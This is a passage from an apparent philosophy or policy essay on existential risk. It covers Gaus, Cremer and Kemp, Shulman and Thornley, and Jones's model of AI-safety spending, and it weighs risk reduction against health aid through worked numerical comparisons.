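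Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that some of these worries still apply to people who try to change institutions. A campaigner who spends her career lobbying for the international body may have only a tiny chance of success. Schmidt and Barrett's reasons therefore bear more on what governments should do than on whether anyone should give up a career in medicine to influence them. The durability of institutions can also do harm, because bad ones can entrench themselves too. A corrupt elite can use its wealth to buy political power, then use that power to extract more wealth.

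### How far away can we judge?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus gave a reason to distrust blueprints in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). We can judge fairly well how a small change would affect a society like ours, but our judgements become less reliable for less familiar arrangements. One cause is that institutions affect one another. Suppose we have a 90% chance of correctly judging the effect of any single reform. If our errors are independent, the chance that we are right about all the reforms in a ten-reform plan is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The ten reforms also form 45 pairs, and any pair may work differently together than separately, as in the case of the paint monopoly that kept pollution down.

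Crooked Timber's *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) explains Gaus's advice with the mountain analogy that Sen and Simmons argued about. A climber should probably go to the top of the mountain she is on, because she probably can't see the highest one and couldn't reach it if she did. The post notes that Gaus doesn't believe there is a highest mountain.

Having more people look for the ideal wouldn't necessarily help. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), Gaus thought that people in a homogeneous society can imagine few alternatives to it, while people in a diverse society can imagine more but disagree about what they are looking for. Even if they agreed on an ideal, they would face what he called "The Choice" between making fairly certain improvements nearby and pursuing something distant and uncertain. Räikkä (2017) replies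 that we can very often do both. A health ministry, for example, can improve accident reporting at home this year while its diplomats work towards a treaty with full inspections. The Choice is difficult only when reaching the ideal requires making things worse first.

Gaus's argument gives reason to distrust high hopes for epistocracy, since no modern democracy has much experience with anything like it. Porter and Gibbons could answer that this lack of experience is why societies should experiment. If both arguments are right, the experiments should start with institutions similar to existing ones, such as letting a randomly selected chamber run one city's emergency stockpile.

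A society can keep its familiar institutions and still face unfamiliar conditions. If anyone could make a virus at home, a country with a two-hundred-year-old constitution would be as far from its past experience as one that had just abolished elections.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

To tell whether an experiment reduces existential risk, people must first know which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has decided this for everyone. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being) and transhumanism (which values exploring ways of living beyond the human).

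They trace this outlook to Bostrom, who counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Many people would find this bizarre. Ord's wording seems more neutral because it refers only to humanity's potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. They would let scientists study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

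They also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed a world in which ordinary people could build weapons of mass destruction and everyone might have to wear cameras and microphones so that the police could intervene in time. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but governments may also claim more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the study didn't measure.

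Cremer and Kemp want democratic control of both research and policy on existential risk. They argue that everyone should have a say because everyone has a stake in humanity's survival. They also think that diverse groups reason better, and that voters would block extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a minute increase in the chance of settling other galaxies. They want citizens' assemblies to review policies before governments adopt them. An assembly might also consider options that experts dismiss, such as banning a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on weather modification.

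Defenders of Bostrom can reply that he described mass surveillance as a response to a hypothetical danger, and that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. Cremer and Kemp accept the second point, but think it risky to rely on one unrepresentative view when nobody is sure which view is right. Their claim about diverse groups, like the jury theorem, is open to doubt about whether the group's members are competent.

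Their hope that voters will prevent abuses is harder to defend. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, one of their own examples of a dangerous emergency law, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Voters are also more likely to block a sacrifice when they would be among the victims, but foreigners and people not yet born can't vote. Schmidt and Barrett ask how attractive an ideal of democracy can be if it excludes most of the people it affects.

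Citizens' assemblies may still do better than ordinary elections, because their members have time to hear evidence and don't need to win votes. Assemblies seem best suited to questions of value. In the world-government case, epidemiologists could estimate how much the government would reduce the risk of an attack, but they have no special authority to say whether that reduction justifies permanently losing some freedom. Assemblies would be harder to involve in decisions that depend on secret information, such as how to make a particular virus more contagious.

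Cremer and Kemp disagree with Porter and Gibbons less than their titles suggest. Porter and Gibbons call a system democratic only if everyone has an equal vote, so a country that replaced elections with random selection would count as one of their non-democratic experiments. Cremer and Kemp define democracy as equal power among many diverse people who deliberate before they decide, so they could call the same country more democratic than before.

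### Experiments when one error is final

Trial and error normally works because people survive the errors. As Porter and Gibbons admit, we can't wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system would have handled it best. We can't learn much from the absence of one either. Suppose a country has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a global disaster under one system and a 0.2% chance under another. After fifty years, the chance that it has caused no disaster is 95% under the safer system and 90% under the other. If we initially thought the country equally likely to have either system, fifty years without a disaster should raise our confidence that it has the safer one from 50% to only 51%.

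Porter and Gibbons would therefore study how well a system produces informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Small accidents could provide evidence much faster. If laboratories average ten minor accidents a year under the safer system and twenty under the more dangerous one, a single year with ten accidents is about twenty times as likely under the safer system. But minor accidents are a good guide only if they have the same causes as disasters. A government could also reduce the number of reported accidents by punishing people who report them, which would increase the danger.

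Rehearsals are even safer. A ministry could put elected politicians, expert panels and randomly chosen citizens through the same twenty simulated outbreaks and compare their decisions. People may act differently when no lives are at stake, but a group that can't agree to close an airport in a rehearsal probably won't agree to close one in a real outbreak.

Real trials are reasonably safe if the damage can't spread. If the city's random chamber mismanages the stockpile, people there may run short of masks until neighbouring cities send some. Experiments with pathogen safety rules are more dangerous because viruses cross borders. Suppose 100 countries each try out looser rules, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of releasing something that kills everyone. After ten years, the chance that at least one has done so is nearly 10%. In most research, trying more versions raises the chance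 that one succeeds, but here it raises the chance that one is fatal. Countries could still experiment safely by agreeing on minimum rules and testing different ways of being stricter.

A trial also needs a way to stop, and Munthe's advice to fix end-points in advance applies here too. A government that has taken emergency powers for two years can extend them unless some other body can refuse. This is a strong practical reason to keep equal votes at the top of the system while experimenting below it. An electorate that can dismiss the people running an experiment can end it if starting it was a mistake. Rawls's parties could require equal votes at the top and still allow most of the trials that Porter and Gibbons want.

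The drawback is that impatient voters may also end experiments that are working. If a chamber prevents a pandemic, voters never see the pandemic and may think the stockpile was a waste of money. A ten-year term that only a two-thirds vote could cut short would protect a good chamber from one bad year, but it would also make a bad chamber harder to remove. That risk is acceptable for a chamber that buys masks, but not for one that commands the army, which could use those ten years to cancel the next election.

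## How does existential risk rank against present needs on each approach?

Whoever controls a public budget has to divide it between dangers that may never arrive and people who need help now. Suppose an aid agency has $100 million. It could save 20,000 lives through health aid, at $5,000 per life, or fund a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If the agency counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the project would save an expected 8,000 lives, so the health aid is better. If it counts the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's arithmetic, the project would save an expected 10 billion.

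If the project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, four times as many as the health aid. The agency should then choose the project even if future people don't matter.

### Which disagreements change the ranking?

The table shows the expected number of lives the project saves under different assumptions. The health aid saves 20,000 lives in every row, if we ignore for now any effect on later generations.

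| Assumption | Risk falls by one in a million | Risk falls by one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| All 10^16 future lives count | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Extinction risk stays at 20% per century | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| No future is worth more than 10^12 lives | up to 1 million | up to 10 million |
| No future is worth more than 10^10 lives | up to 10,000 | up to 100,000 |
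| Lives count for 0.1% less with each year of delay | 18,000 | 180,000 |

The third row uses Thorstad's model with 8 billion lives in each century. In the last row, the population is a billion and each person lives for a century, so 10 million lives begin every year. With the discount, these future lives count as much as 10 billion present ones, and adding the 8 billion people alive today brings the total to 18 billion.

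In the right-hand column, the project wins in every row, so the agency can fund it without settling any of these disagreements. In the left-hand column, the health aid wins in three rows and loses in the other three. The result there depends heavily on whether future lives count and whether their value has a ceiling, and much less on the exact size of the future. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 would have to be 500,000 times too high for the health aid to match the project.

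The columns differ only in how well the project is assumed to work, and nobody can estimate an effect on extinction risk to within a factor of ten. If only present people count, the health aid is better unless the project lowers the risk by more than one in 400,000. Adjusting the estimate toward a prior, as Karnofsky recommends, could reverse the result even in the right-hand column. For example, if the agency's prior is that such projects are on average half as good as health aid, with a standard deviation of 1, then an estimate that this project is 4 times as good, with a standard error of 4, falls to about 0.7 times, which makes the health aid better.

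The simpler rules give different answers again. Maxipok favours the project in both columns, because health aid barely affects the risk of extinction. A robust satisficer could require a minimum amount of each. Munthe's limits don't rank the two options, but an agency that had capped its work on existential risk at $20 million would save 16,000 lives with the rest of the money, whichever theory was correct.

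### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity survives.

One calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk, which is about 1.85% per decade if it is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten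 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To compare the cost with the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate this from what people will pay to avoid small risks, for example from the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, and $7 million is the bottom of its range.

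On the most cautious assumptions, the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone would justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

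The weakest step is the claim about how much the package lowers the risk, which rests on judgement rather than measurement. They ask us to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious assumptions, the package fails the test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. On the assumptions they prefer, the threshold is 0.025 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction they expect.

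Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can rest on a disaster that has happened. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. Pandemics that bad seem to occur about once a century, so this reduction would cut the yearly risk by about a fifth.

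### Whose lives does the budget have to save?

Catastrophe prevention can pass an American cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than health aid. If the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000 to save, more than three times as much as through health aid. A government that compares the package with other domestic safety spending should probably fund it, but an aid agency that counts everyone alive today and no future people should fund bed nets first.

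The $100 million budget shows the same difference. The project that cuts extinction risk by one in a million saves 330 Americans in expectation. A safety regulation that barely passes the test at $7 million a life would save about 14 with the same money, and bed nets for other countries would save hardly any Americans. A government that counts only its own citizens therefore ranks the project first, but one that counts everyone alive ranks health aid above it.

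These figures also give some idea of how realistic the two columns are. On the more hopeful estimate, the $400 billion package would reduce risk by 0.5 percentage points, an average of slightly more than one in a million for each $100 million. A project that achieved one in 100,000 for the same amount would be eight times as effective as that average, and the estimate covers catastrophes that humanity would survive.

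### Why stop at the cost-benefit level?

Someone who thinks it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed would want governments to do much more to reduce existential risk. Shulman and Thornley describe how governments might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave and would train to rebuild civilisation. Governments would fund this by raising taxes on consumption and cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

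Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government couldn't adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens would withdraw their support. They also mention moral objections to imposing a policy that citizens reject, and say longtermists should respect other people's preferences.

They add that stopping at the cost-benefit level would lose little, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first figure and better monitoring the second. Either alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only a further quarter of a point.

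Some measures, such as refuges in which a few survivors could restart civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could raise that amount by persuading people. In one study, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to imagine a future much better than the present.

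A strong longtermist could accept all of this and still want to spend more. If the more expensive policy lowered the risk of extinction by one more part in a million, it would save another 10 billion lives in expectation, assuming 10^16 future lives. Diminishing returns therefore give this person no moral reason to stop, but the likely reaction of voters gives them a practical one, since if a government loses office over its underground colonies, its successor may cancel the vaccine programme too. That is non-ideal reasoning, and it would no longer apply if voters changed their minds. The duty to respect citizens' preferences is a more lasting reason, although people not yet born will have preferences too, and no survey can include them.

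### Jones's model of spending on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the same approach for AI alone and recommends far more spending. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

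For ten years in his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. Without spending on safety, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of that period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The person cares only about their own future, and spends on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption.

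With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them.

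Spending nothing on safety is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. On Jones's main assumptions, the first dollar spent brings about three dollars' worth of benefit. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would bring only about 30 cents' worth, so it would be better not to spend it.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend was far greater than current spending, and his modelling suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The simulations make 1% a reasonable bet but don't establish it as a minimum. Averaging the best amounts for many possible worlds also isn't the same as finding the best single amount for someone who doesn't know which world they live in.

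Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the whole decade, less than two weeks of spending at Jones's rate of $310 billion a year. They estimate the cost of specific measures, while Jones assumes a relationship between money and safety and calculates how much to spend. His model can't show whether there are enough useful projects to absorb that much money. It also compares safety with a rich country's consumption, so it doesn't rank AI safety against fighting malaria.

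Jones's limit depends on leaving out most future people. When he counts one future generation as large as the present population, optimal spending on risk reduction rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. If we put 10^16 future people into his equation and value each of them as he does, it rises to about 99%. People couldn't live on the remaining 1%, though the model assumes they could. At that point existential risk absorbs nearly all resources, as in Munthe's black hole.

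### Does health aid have permanent effects too?

So far we have assumed that saving people from malaria has no effect on later generations. On that assumption, the project seems to beat the health aid easily when we count all future lives. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question a similar assumption, that the population recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction.

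They compare catastrophes by their "long-term value ratio", which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because both percentages are 100%. A disaster that kills 10% of people now has a ratio of 0.5 if 5% of lives are lost in the long run, and 2 if 20% are. (A summary that Alexandrie posted online mistakenly reverses these two cases.) If governments already divide their money in the best way for people alive today, an extra dollar does the most long-term good where the ratio is highest. If they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, the ratio understates the value of preventing extinction.

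The ratio depends on how many children the survivors have. On the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so people become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves the population half as large for as long as those norms last.

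A third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, includes two opposing effects of higher wages. Parents can afford more children, but each hour spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers if a disaster kills less than about 13% of people. After a larger disaster, the percentage loss eventually grows. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%, though Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact numbers.

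If a nuclear war destroyed half of all factories along with half of all people, the survivors would have as much capital per worker as before and no economic reason to change the size of their families. The population would therefore stay at half its former size. So on this model too, preventing such a war could be as valuable in the long run, per present life saved, as preventing extinction.

Saving lives could have a permanent effect for the same reason. The agency's health aid would add 20,000 people to the current population of 8 billion. If the population stayed larger by the same proportion, the aid would add 25 billion lives to a future of 10^16 lives, compared with 10 billion for the project that cuts extinction risk by one in a million. The aid's total would be 2.5 times the project's, the same ratio as when only present people count, because including future people multiplies both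 totals by the same factor.

But the increase would have to last for a billion years. If the chance of that is less than 40%, the project is better, and I think the chance is far lower. If people eventually run short of land, the gain will disappear, as in the Malthusian model. Parents who want a particular family size may also have fewer children when more of them survive, which would cancel some of the increase from the start.

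Alexandrie and Eden try to make the effect last longer by combining bed nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of investment for each person saved, so that capital grows along with the population. Assuming 10^24 future lives, they calculate that $100 spent this way saves about 1,000 times as many lives as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for biosecurity spending. But Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that $100 million lowers extinction risk by only two in ten billion, far less than the agency's project would. With the agency's budget, the combined programme would save 2,222 lives now and add at most 2.8 billion later, fewer than the project's 10 billion.

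They don't present their programme as a serious rival for funding, and they admit that cloning or copying minds onto computers could make today's population models irrelevant. But anyone who says that only extinction has permanent effects is also predicting how people will reproduce in the distant future.

### Can we reasonably care more about nearer wellbeing?

Caring less about wellbeing the later it occurs would also favour health aid. The economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and most philosophers agree. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek say that philosophers have rejected this preference too quickly. They think our position in time can give us reasons to care more about earlier wellbeing, without claiming that a happy year is worth less in itself if it comes later. Similarly,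 parents can care more about their own child without believing that the child matters more than other children.

They discuss several reasons to give priority to people alive now. Later people will probably be better off, so a concern for equality favours the present generation. Our ties to people usually weaken the further away they are in time. Future people may never exist, either because humanity dies out or because our choices lead to different people being born. Finally, nobody can help people in the past, so more people can help later generations than earlier ones.

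Their argument depends most on this last reason. They imagine two collapsed mineshafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can travel only from A to B. Miners trapped in A can get help only from others in A, while those trapped in B can get help from people in either shaft. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore think that rescuers in A should give priority to the people beside them.

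The number of people involved can strengthen the reason. If only two people can save a trapped miner and one refuses, the rescue depends entirely on the other. If 200 people can each save one of 100 trapped miners, 100 of them can refuse and there will still be enough rescuers for every miner. Beard and Kaczmarek compare the first case to our position towards people alive now and the second to our position towards future people.

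The main objection is that these are reasons to discount something other than time. Parfit pointed out that some future people will be poor, and that their being born among richer people is no reason to neglect them. Andreas Mogensen thinks we may care more about the next generation than about later ones, but says this is ultimately because of distance in the family tree. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that each reason may be open to this objection on its own, but think the reasons are stronger together. Even so, the trapped miners will die if the 200 miners who could save them all expect someone else to act.

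Anyone who prefers nearer wellbeing must also choose a discount rate, and very small differences in that rate can change the ranking. The health aid ranks above the first project at 0.1% a year, by 20,000 lives to 18,000, but below it at any rate under about 0.08%. If 8 billion people live at a time instead of one billion, the break-even rate rises to about 0.67%. A constant extinction risk of the same size would have the same effect on the calculation, even for someone with no preference about time.

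Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a preference for nearer wellbeing probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk. This is right about the project in the right-hand column, which comes out ahead even if we count only present lives, but too strong for the project in the left-hand column, which such a preference can push below the health aid. The mineshaft example suggests another reason to agree with them, which is that others will be able to help future people with most of their problems, but no one will be able to undo an extinction this century.

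### Dividing the money among moral outlooks

An agency that can't decide which theory is correct could maximise expected value across the theories, but the theory with the largest numbers would then almost always determine the choice. In the left-hand column, the agency would have to fund the project if it gave slightly more than one chance in a million to the view that all 10^16 future lives count. The forum post *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024) describes the result as the "total subjugation of all other values". It considers the reply that people still need rest and friendship to keep working, and presents this as bleak because it treats the rest of life only as a means to serve a single cause.

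The agency could instead divide its budget among the outlooks it takes seriously. Suppose it gives $50 million each to the health aid and the risk-reduction project, and half the money buys half the reduction in risk. The health aid saves 10,000 lives. The project saves 4,000 present lives in expectation, or 5 billion if all future lives count. Each outlook gets a share of the budget, even if far more lives are at stake according to another.

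The main objection to splitting the budget is that it protects other outlooks only by ignoring how much is at stake on each. Someone who counts all future lives will say that the agency has given up 5 billion lives in expectation to save 10,000. The agency can reply that it doesn't want claims like this to decide the whole budget, but it still has to explain why each side should get half. If shares depend on confidence, the agency has to say how confident it is in each outlook. If every outlook gets an equal share, supporters of the project can split into two slightly different schools and ask for two-thirds of the money.

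Even if the shares are somewhat arbitrary, they can be a useful starting point for negotiation. Suppose a $100 million pandemic programme would save 15,000 present lives in expectation and lower the risk of extinction by eight in ten million. The equal split would save 14,000 present lives, or add 5 billion lives if all future lives count. The programme does better on both measures, with 15,000 and 8 billion, so both sides should agree to pool their money to fund it.

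Shulman and Thornley recommend a compromise of this kind. They fear that citizens who expect longtermists to impose heavy burdens whenever they gain power will keep them out of politics. Opposing groups may also spend large sums on lobbying that cancels out. Longtermists who publicly commit to the cost-benefit level, plus whatever citizens will pay for altruistic reasons, could get much of what they want without this fight. But they would have to keep that commitment once they had enough influence to break it, when 10^16 lives would still seem to be at stake.

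### Does worrying about extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

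The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim is simply false. It points out that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was unlikely to be biased in its favour. In a University of Zurich press release, she said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

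The experiments support her version. They are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. But participants could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas an agency can't spend the same $100 million twice. Legislatures also have limited time for hearings, and newspapers have a limited number of reporters. Reading headlines in a survey also may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. To find out whether existential risk displaces other causes, researchers would need to track budgets and legislative time, or at least ask participants to divide a fixed sum.

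Worry doesn't always lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue in a preprint that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation over AI. They think people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect such warnings with their own lives. They also think concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the headlines about extinction may have left people's other worries unchanged partly because nobody had to give anything up.
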